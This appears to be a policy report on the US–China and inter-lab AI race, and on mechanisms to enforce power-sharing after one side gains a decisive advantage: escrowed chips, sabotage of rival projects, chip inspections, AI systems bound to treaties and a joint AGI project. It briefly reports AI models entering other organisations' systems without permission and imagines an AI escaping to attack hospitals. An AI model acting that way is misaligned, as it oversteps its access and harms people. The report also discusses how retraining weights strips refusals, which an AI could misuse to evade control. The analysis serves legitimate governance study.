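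OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on 30 November. In it, Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (2026), every lab would have to prove that its safeguards worked before crossing each new threshold. Altman and Brockman write that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control of its future.

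Of these commitments and proposals, this one could do the most to reduce the need for insurance. If every developer stopped at the same ceiling, those behind could catch up, and nobody could use a lead to dominate the rest. But the limits could loosen as people became more confident in safety techniques, and the leading company would have the strongest motive to declare itself confident. To address concentrated power, OpenAI relies on competition rather than a promise from the winner to share it.

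| Commitment or proposal | Sharing or restraint | Who checks | What a breach would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety work by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind | Neither; cooperation on safety | The three companies | Rivals' goodwill; no known penalty |
| White House accord | Restraint, through internal controls | Auditors and board committees | Reputation, and perhaps tougher laws |
| Paris Call | Mostly disclosure | Outside testers, "where appropriate" | Reputation |
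| Anthropic's delay and other voluntary steps | Restraint | Embedded evaluators | Reputation, staff and recruits |
| Anthropic's proposed legislation | Restraint | Auditors and embedded evaluators | Depends on the law |
| OpenAI's limits on superintelligence | Restraint | Not settled | Nothing until others adopt them |
| Manchester Compact | Disclosure and oversight | Independent checkers | Nothing until governments agree on it |

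### What Washington and Beijing offered each other

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September, the White House announced a dialogue with China "to exchange views on risks and benefits" of AI, and China's State Council used nearly the same words. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements. The two governments also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents and planned their next exchange for November. They will also speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

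*Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that, according to the White House, Trump and Xi both accepted the term "super intelligence". The English statement from China's State Council still used "AI".

In the passages on AI, neither government offered the other revenue, computing power, technology or a say over AI systems. The two governments can evidently trade in specific quantities when they want to, as they did on other subjects. China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028, each side promised better tariff treatment for $30 billion of goods, and two pandas are going to an American zoo, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026).

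A channel for incidents could still prevent a disaster. If an AI system escaped from an American company and attacked Chinese hospitals, for example, a quick explanation might persuade Beijing that the American government wasn't behind the attack. Such a channel benefits both countries while they compete, but it gives nothing to the one that loses the race.

Trump's interest in going further seems limited. Within about a week of the visit, he had rejected calls to work with China on AI safety (The Star, *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety*, 2026). He has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, whereas Xi said the technology must develop under human control.

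American advocates of talks with China are not proposing to share either. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls", which restrict China's access to advanced chips. These controls make an American defeat less likely and, unlike the technology sharing that Stafford and Trager modelled, reduce China's ability to punish a broken promise.

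Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project put much more weight on a deal. They think that making the risks very small would take many years of slower progress, and that the American lead over China is far too short for that. They want the United States to pause its AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If that failed and China was determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. A pause would use up some of the American lead and bring the odds closer to even, which by the logic of insurance should make the United States more interested in sharing power, although the deal Lifland's group wants is an agreement to slow down.

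### Why nobody has offered to share

Fear of accidents best explains what the companies agreed to. Before the White House accord, which includes a clause on unintended hacking, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed similar incidents. But this fear does not explain why nobody offered to share power. In the models of Bova and colleagues and of Gan, competitors take fewer risks when the winner keeps less of the prize, so a developer that fears accidents has a reason to propose sharing power as well as the measures the companies agreed to.

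Antitrust law is an obstacle to agreements between companies. It generally forbids competitors from dividing a market or jointly restricting what they produce, and a pact to split the profits from AGI could look like a cartel. Lehane said that OpenAI saw no need for a waiver to cooperate on safety. Amodei thinks that some forms of coordination on the pace of progress are legally difficult and will need government support. American regulators have signalled that they are sceptical of an exemption. A bill by Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff would exempt only the sharing of data on biological threats, cyberattacks and Chinese espionage, and would not cover an agreement about profits or the pace of progress.

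Antitrust law does not explain everything, though. A company could promise part of its profits to the public, as O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in "The Windfall Clause", without consulting its competitors. Governments can make treaties with each other without an antitrust exemption.

Fear of regulation could also explain why companies signed the White House accord. Trump opposes new safety rules and said that AI companies should police themselves, and signing gave him some evidence that they could. This fear explains the later proposals less well, since Amodei is asking Congress to limit his own company and OpenAI has supported several bipartisan efforts to prevent catastrophic AI incidents. A company might welcome rules that its rivals would find harder to follow, but that doesn't easily explain why Anthropic accepted its delay before any law required one.

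Publicity matters more when companies are raising money, as Anthropic and OpenAI both were in September. Basu describes a leaked Anthropic prospectus that set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A safety promise can reassure investors, but a promise to share profits reduces their returns. If they expected Anthropic to give away a tenth of its future profits, a $2 trillion valuation would fall by about $200 billion. It is probably too late for either company to adopt a Windfall Clause cheaply.

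Leaders may also refuse insurance because they expect to win. At the White House, Amodei said that "we can win safely" if the companies worked with the president, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. But his own estimate of the US lead over China gives little reason to be nearly certain of winning. With a lead of six months, the United States would have a 69% or 84% chance of winning in the table above, and a cautious country should still insure at those odds.

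His objection to sharing with China may have little to do with the odds. He writes that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Someone who believes this could find a Chinese share of the future almost as unacceptable as a Chinese victory, like the ideologues who pose a problem for Forethought's model. Such a person would see a closer race as a reason to speed up. If many American officials feel the same way, the insurance argument may apply better to competing American companies than to the two governments.

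The commitment problem is harder to detect. If it were the main obstacle, governments would probably discuss sharing and then fail to agree because neither trusted the other to follow through. They might even sign a promise they did not expect to hold, since in Forethought's model they would lose little by signing. Governments have done neither in public. Distrust is easier to see in the plans for restraint, where Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down.

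Governments may see no point in negotiating over a promise that nobody would believe, or they may never have seriously considered the idea. Either would explain their silence. Forethought published its model of the bargain only in March 2026, and these agreements cover about three months. If one government made a serious offer and the other refused it for lack of a guarantee, that would be much better evidence of a commitment problem.

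## What could enforce a sharing agreement once a winner emerges

If the companies or governments of 2026 promised to share a victory, the losers would need a way to make the winner keep its promise. Earlier promises give some idea of what works, although in those cases no winner had a decisive strategic advantage.

| Promise | Odds at signing | What losing meant | Who could punish the winner | How visible a breach was | Outcome |
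|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea's court, 1987 | Three nearly equal factions | Loss of office, and prison for some | Rivals who might win the next election | High | Held |
| Mexico's court, 1994 | Ruling party ahead but weakening | Loss of office and policies | Parties that could block amendments | High | Held until 2024 |
| Thailand's court, 1997 | Several competing parties | Loss of office | Rival parties, until one leader pulled ahead | High | Undermined after 2001 |
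| Colombia's National Front, 1957 | Nobody knew who would govern first | Rule by the other party, or more violence | The other party, which held half of all posts | High | Held until 1974 |
| Sudan's handover, 2019 | Generals far stronger | Prosecution for generals, military rule for civilians | Protesters and foreign donors | High | Broken in 2021 |
| Anglo-American atomic promises, 1943–44 | United States far ahead | Dependence on an ally | Britain, which held uranium | Low, because the texts were secret | Mostly ended by 1948 |
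| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Nobody knew who would gain | A weaker claim to land of unknown value | The other signatories | High, with inspections at any time | Still in force |
| Seabed treaty, 1982 | Industrial countries far ahead | Little for rich countries, lost revenue for others | Other members, if they agree on a response | High | Weakened in 1994, and the US may now license mining outside it |
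| OpenAI's nonprofit control, 2015 | OpenAI looked unlikely to win | No public say over AGI | Two attorneys general | High | In force, with nearly the same people on both boards |
| OpenAI's profit cap, 2019 | OpenAI still behind Google | A smaller public share of a huge profit | Nonprofit directors and two attorneys general | High | Removed in 2025 |
| Anthropic's trust, 2023 | Close race | No outside say over the company | Trustees, unless enough shareholders overrule them | Partial | Untested |

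Most of the promises that held left somebody able to punish the winner. South Korea's factions could return to power, Colombia's parties each held half the government, and OpenAI needed two attorneys general not to object to its restructuring. Promises failed when the punishment was too weak, as in Sudan, where losing foreign aid did not make the generals hand over power, or when the winner escaped it, as in Mexico. It helped if the parties had equal chances of winning when they signed, but that did not protect Thailand's court once one leader pulled ahead. Making violations visible was not enough to prevent them either, as the coup in Khartoum showed.

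There are exceptions, but in none of the four below did a winner keep a burdensome promise after everyone else had lost the means to punish it for breaking that promise. Britain had uranium that the United States needed, but gave up its veto because it needed American aid more. The attorneys general could have objected when OpenAI removed its profit cap, but they accepted the nonprofit's new shares as a fair exchange. Colombia's Conservatives left office in 1974 with no promise of another turn, though they kept half the cabinet. The Antarctic Treaty may have lasted partly because nobody has yet had much to gain by breaking it.

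### How much punishment would be enough

Suppose a country has won 10,000 units in Forethought's model and has promised half of them to the loser. It can safely keep 5,000 units, or try to take all 10,000 and risk ending up with 1. The table gives the smallest risk of failure that would deter it from trying. The last two columns each change one assumption: the winner has promised only a tenth, or a failed attempt leaves it with 1,000 units. All calculations in this part are original to this report.

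| Attitude to risk | Promised half | Promised a tenth | Promised half, milder punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 8% | 1% | 30% |
| Square root | 30% | 5% | 43% |
| Risk-neutral | 50% | 10% | 56% |

With logarithmic utility, an 8% chance of failure is enough to deter a winner from trying to take everything. The same chance of losing the race makes an even split worth signing in the first place, because in both cases the country is choosing between a guaranteed half and a gamble for everything. The countries most willing to sign are therefore also the easiest to deter, as long as their attitude to risk doesn't change. If a new leader's utility rose with the square of resources, deterrence would require a 75% chance of failure.

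To create even an 8% risk, others must notice the breach in time, decide to respond, and succeed. If each step is equally likely, its chance must be at least 42% to deter a winner with logarithmic utility, 67% with square-root utility, and 79% if the winner is indifferent to risk. Weak penalties may not deter the winner at all. A winner that expected to lose 40% of its gains to sanctions would still keep 6,000 units, more than it would have by sharing.

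A winner with a complete decisive advantage would face no risk of retaliation. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that strikes first must fear the weapons that survive. In its model of AGI, the loser has nothing left to strike back with. That assumption may be too strong for real states. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) point out that before a state could dominate a nuclear power, it would have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a tolerable level, which they say may not be possible. Even so, a loser that kept some nuclear weapons might hesitate to use them over a broken sharing agreement, because the winner could then destroy it.

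Patell and Guest consider a narrower promise than sharing power, in which the United States pledges not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. They find that the usual reasons to believe a state's promises become weak. A dominant state could largely ignore foreign disapproval, and American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country gained from it. Making a large sacrifice in advance would prove little, because an aggressive government would also make it, wait until it was strong enough and then attack.

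They are more hopeful about governments that are unsure whether the United States could gain such an advantage or would abuse it. Modest reassurance might be enough to keep a rival like that from starting a war, but a country waiting for half of all future resources would need much stronger reassurance.

### Leaving a deposit

A country could hand valuable assets to a third party, which would return them only if the country kept its promise. Patell and Guest call this an escrow mechanism. The difficulties they see are deciding when to return the assets, deciding how much to ask for, and stopping a powerful winner from taking them back.

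The size of the deposit is a serious problem in Forethought's model. Each country starts with 10 units and could win 10,000, so even if it deposited everything it owned, it would risk only a thousandth of what it could win. To deter a winner from breaking a promise to share half, its deposit would have to be worth at least 5,000 units by the time the race ended. A third party would then hold as much as the winner owed the loser, and it would be simpler to give the loser those assets directly.

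Patell and Guest suggest depositing AI chips instead. The United States could keep many of its chips in a country it did not control and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke the agreement. The deposit would become more valuable as AI advanced, and the United States would never need to ask for it back. The main weakness is that a winner could build enough chips at home before breaking its promise.

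### Growing at the same pace

Forethought's first proposal is balanced growth, in which both sides keep pace and retaliate against small breaches. It works only if each side can see what the other has and cares enough about the future. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty is a loose precedent, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences against nuclear missiles so that each remained vulnerable to the other. AI rivals might similarly keep the ability to disable each other's systems.

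*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) calculates how long this kind of vulnerability might last. Its model covers an agreement to pause AI development rather than to share its benefits, but the problem of detecting cheating is similar. In the main example, the lagging country is six months behind and would need 12 months of secret work to catch up with a leader that had stopped. A 32% chance of detection during that time is enough to deter it, because detection would restart a race it would rather avoid. If it cheated anyway, it would still have a 68% chance of success.

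Both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a country that starts cheating later can advance faster. After two years, catching up takes only 5.7 months. Inspectors must therefore find violations sooner, which costs more. By about month 19 of a planned 36, this monitoring costs more than either country gains from the agreement. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last until about month 32. Gan chose the costs and national payoffs for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts.

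A more equal race is harder to monitor. If the trailing country has as much computing power as the leader, it needs only 4.4 months to catch up, and in Gan's example the agreement is unworkable from the start. The insurance argument is strongest for closely matched rivals, but they would also have the least time to respond to a breach.

### Sabotage before anyone wins

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes a more aggressive kind of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A country that saw a rival about to gain overwhelming power through AI would disable the rival's project. It could begin with covert sabotage or cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), which defends the plan, argues that such projects are easy targets today because they need enormous, hot data centres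 and most AI companies have lax security.

David Abecassis objects that AI might go from automating its own development to superintelligence in days or weeks, before anyone could react. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections put this at months or years. Others doubt that the threat of sabotage would deter anyone, since a country would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a determined country would have to spend heavily to protect its project, which would slow it down.

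*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction (2025)* points out that both sides need to be able to see each other's work clearly and disrupt it. However, *Against racing to AGI (2025)* warns that better surveillance and stronger cybersecurity could make covert sabotage impossible, leaving only the threat of missile attacks. A missile attack would be a dangerous response to an ambiguous intelligence report.

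Sabotage cannot make a winner share, but it could give the weaker side leverage before anyone has won. A country able to sabotage its rival's project could demand a share in return for letting the project continue. This would work only if it collected enough of that share before the project succeeded.

### Tracking chips and inspecting data centres

Counting chips is a less violent way to detect a breach. Scher and colleagues' draft restraint agreement would require countries to move any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into monitored facilities. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check what each facility was doing. Similar inspections could support a sharing agreement by showing whether one side was secretly pulling ahead.

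The inspectors' task would get harder every year. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train an AI to a given level falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, inspectors would have to lower the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and to less than one chip after three. The plan therefore restricts research as well. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could enforce those restrictions because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills. But the small number of researchers would matter much less once AI systems could do the research.

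Enforcement would fall mainly to the United States and China, the two countries with the most to gain from cheating. In MIRI's *Summary* of the plan, both sit on a council that approves surprise inspections and decides by unanimous consent, which would seem to let either country block an inspection of its own facilities. Both would also use their own intelligence services, and any member could respond to credible evidence of a violation with sanctions or, in an emergency, a limited cyber or military attack. As with the Baruch Plan, the right to respond would matter only if the other members were still strong enough to use it.

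Chips could also enforce some rules themselves. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (2025)* compares this with agreements that either side can abandon at once. If one side breaks such an agreement, the other can do the same, so the first gains little. Rules built into chips are harder to break, but a country that secretly found a way around them could pull ahead while its rival was still trying to unlock its own chips. Built-in rules might still be safer where even brief cheating could produce a decisive advantage.

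### Renegotiating in stages

Forethought suggests that a first agreement could cover only the resources likely to be useful within about 20 years, with a promise to negotiate again near the end of that period. The winner would have to give up less at each stage, so it would be less tempted to break the promise. A country that fell behind might also need protection only until it caught up.

But staged renegotiation has no penalties, and a side with a decisive advantage at the review could offer the other almost nothing without breaking any rules. Some other mechanism has to keep the parties roughly equal until the review.

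### AI systems built to carry out the agreement

A threat to retaliate is hard to believe if carrying it out would harm the country that made it. Forethought proposes handing the decision to AI systems that would respond automatically, with a small response to a small breach. The Soviet Union's "Dead Hand", a system for launching nuclear weapons after an attack on its leaders, was a much cruder version. A country could also install AI systems that would damage its own assets if it broke the agreement. Its rival would need to inspect those systems to confirm that they would work as claimed.

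Another approach is to build AI that refuses to help break the agreement. Patell and Guest suggest writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that define how American AI systems should behave. They also discuss "active shields", weapons that could fire only in response to an attack. These ideas would limit what a winner could do to others, but to enforce a sharing agreement, the systems would also have to transfer resources that their owner now wanted to keep.

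Nobody yet knows how to make an AI refuse reliably. Even if one country managed it, its rival would have to confirm that every known system would refuse and that no secret system existed. Ruling out secret systems might require tracking computing power across the whole country. Even after a system passed inspection, anyone with access to its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) could cheaply retrain it to stop refusing.

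The promise would then have to carry over to each new generation of AI. Patell and Guest suggest that every system could refuse to help build any successor that lacks the same commitment. This would probably be even harder to achieve, and dangerous if the first version contained a mistake, because the same feature would prevent people from correcting it. Another problem is that an AI that would never attack another country might still design a material or machine that people later used in an attack.

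### An enforcer that both sides build

The two countries could build an independent, AI-controlled military force strong enough to deter either of them, instead of binding their own systems. Forethought acknowledges that a world police force has never been feasible, because whoever captured it would gain enormous power. But it argues that AI might change this if the two sides could design the controlling systems together and make them easy to check and hard to tamper with.

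By the earlier calculation, the force might need only an 8% to 50% chance of defeating the winner, depending on the winner's attitude to risk. The force would also solve a problem Walter found in civil wars, where outside powers may promise to protect a settlement and then decide it isn't worth fighting for.

The enforcer has to be strong before either country wins and stay strong afterward. Both countries would need to keep giving it systems comparable to their best, including their secret ones. Each would worry that the other had hidden a way to take control of it. If the designers made a mistake, they could create an armed AI that neither government could stop.

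### Developing AGI together

Finally, Forethought proposes that the two sides merge some functions until each depends on the other. European countries gradually did this with trade and competition policy, and many also adopted a shared currency, partly to make another war less likely. Rivals could do the same with AI by developing it in one shared project.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) sets out a detailed design modelled on Intelsat, an international organisation for satellite communications. The founders would be the United States, its four closest intelligence partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four countries essential for making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). They would agree not to train the most advanced AI outside the project.

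The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions alone. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or changing its basic aims, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. Other countries that stopped training frontier models would receive some of the profits, access to AI products and a promise that the project would not violate their sovereignty.

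To keep the United States from seizing the project, half of the computing power would be outside the country, and leaders of all the founding members would have access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would also encrypt each model's weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

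These safeguards would work early in a breach, unlike a fine or a lawsuit. But the project would have to assemble the weights somewhere to run a model, and a country that copied them there might no longer need the shared data centres. The switches also stop the AI for everyone, including the country that uses them. The founders would have the most leverage before joining, while the United States still needed their chips and equipment.

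The draft treaty is also temporary, and members would agree on permanent arrangements within five years of developing AGI, or in 2045 if that came first. They could therefore be negotiating the most important terms when one of them had the least need to compromise. China would be welcome to join but would not be a founder, because Forethought presumes that the United States would not agree to that. The project could protect US allies from the United States while the two main rivals, the United States and China, kept racing.

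### If one side breaks through in secret

Suppose one country secretly develops an AI that will give it a decisive advantage within weeks. Some mechanisms depend on a rival noticing and reacting, while others might already be in its way:

| Mechanism | Could it survive a secret breakthrough? | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced growth | No, because retaliation would come too late | Faster and cheaper detection |
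| Sabotage | Only if spies found the project in time | A reliable view of rival projects |
| Chip tracking and inspection | Only if the breakthrough needed many chips | Reliable checks on how chips are used, and on research |
| Staged renegotiation | No, because the winner would dictate the next terms | A way to keep the parties equal |
| AI systems bound to the agreement | Yes, if the country had no other advanced systems | Reliable refusals, and proof that no secret systems exist |
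| Joint enforcer | Yes, if it was still strong enough | AI that both sides could trust with weapons |
| Joint development | Yes, if the breakthrough happened inside the project | Secure shared control, and willingness to give up national projects |

The measures governments could start soonest are tracking AI chips, inspecting data centres and preparing sabotage, but these offer little protection after a secret breakthrough. The mechanisms that might still work after a breakthrough need technology that doesn't exist, and rivals would have to trust it before seeing it tested. The early measures could still help by slowing the race while researchers worked on those mechanisms.

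Forethought is unsure whether a deal of this size could hold but is more hopeful than not, partly because countries could combine several mechanisms. If three independent mechanisms each gave a winner who broke the deal a 10% risk of failure, the combined risk would be 27%. That would be enough to deter a winner with logarithmic utility and almost enough to deter one with square-root utility. In practice the mechanisms would not be independent, because a single secret breakthrough could defeat balanced growth, sabotage and inspections at once.

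### Sharing to make rule cheaper

A winner might also have its own reasons to share. In *After Victory* (2001), the political scientist John Ikenberry studied how the winners of major wars rebuilt international order, including after 1815, 1919 and 1945. He argues that powerful states try to build stable and cooperative relations, and that their success depends on how well they can commit themselves and restrain their power. In the bargain he describes, the leading state accepts limits and gives weaker states a voice. In return they accept its leadership, so it spends less on enforcing its will and can preserve its gains for longer.

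In Forethought's model, a winner that took everything would do better to share half only if controlling the loser by force would use up more than half of the winner's resources. A promise to share a tenth would be worth keeping if force used up more than a tenth. Promises to share a small portion again look much easier to sustain than promises to share equally.

AI could weaken this motive by making force easier to use. A government that once needed soldiers, police and officials to control a hostile population might be able to use machines instead. A permanent winner would also have less reason to preserve its gains through institutions, because it would not expect to decline. Patell and Guest think a dominant United States might still prefer being admired to being feared, but they doubt this would be enough to make its promises credible.

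The evidence from past wars is also open to dispute. Schweller (2001), in *The Problem of International Order Revisited*, praises Ikenberry's account of how winners have used institutions but doubts that organisations such as NATO limit a dominant state. The United States joined NATO in 1949, the year after it ended Britain's veto over the atomic bomb. It would commit to defending its allies but would not let one of them control its most powerful weapon. It also needed those allies against the Soviet Union, whereas a country that had defeated every rival would have no such need.
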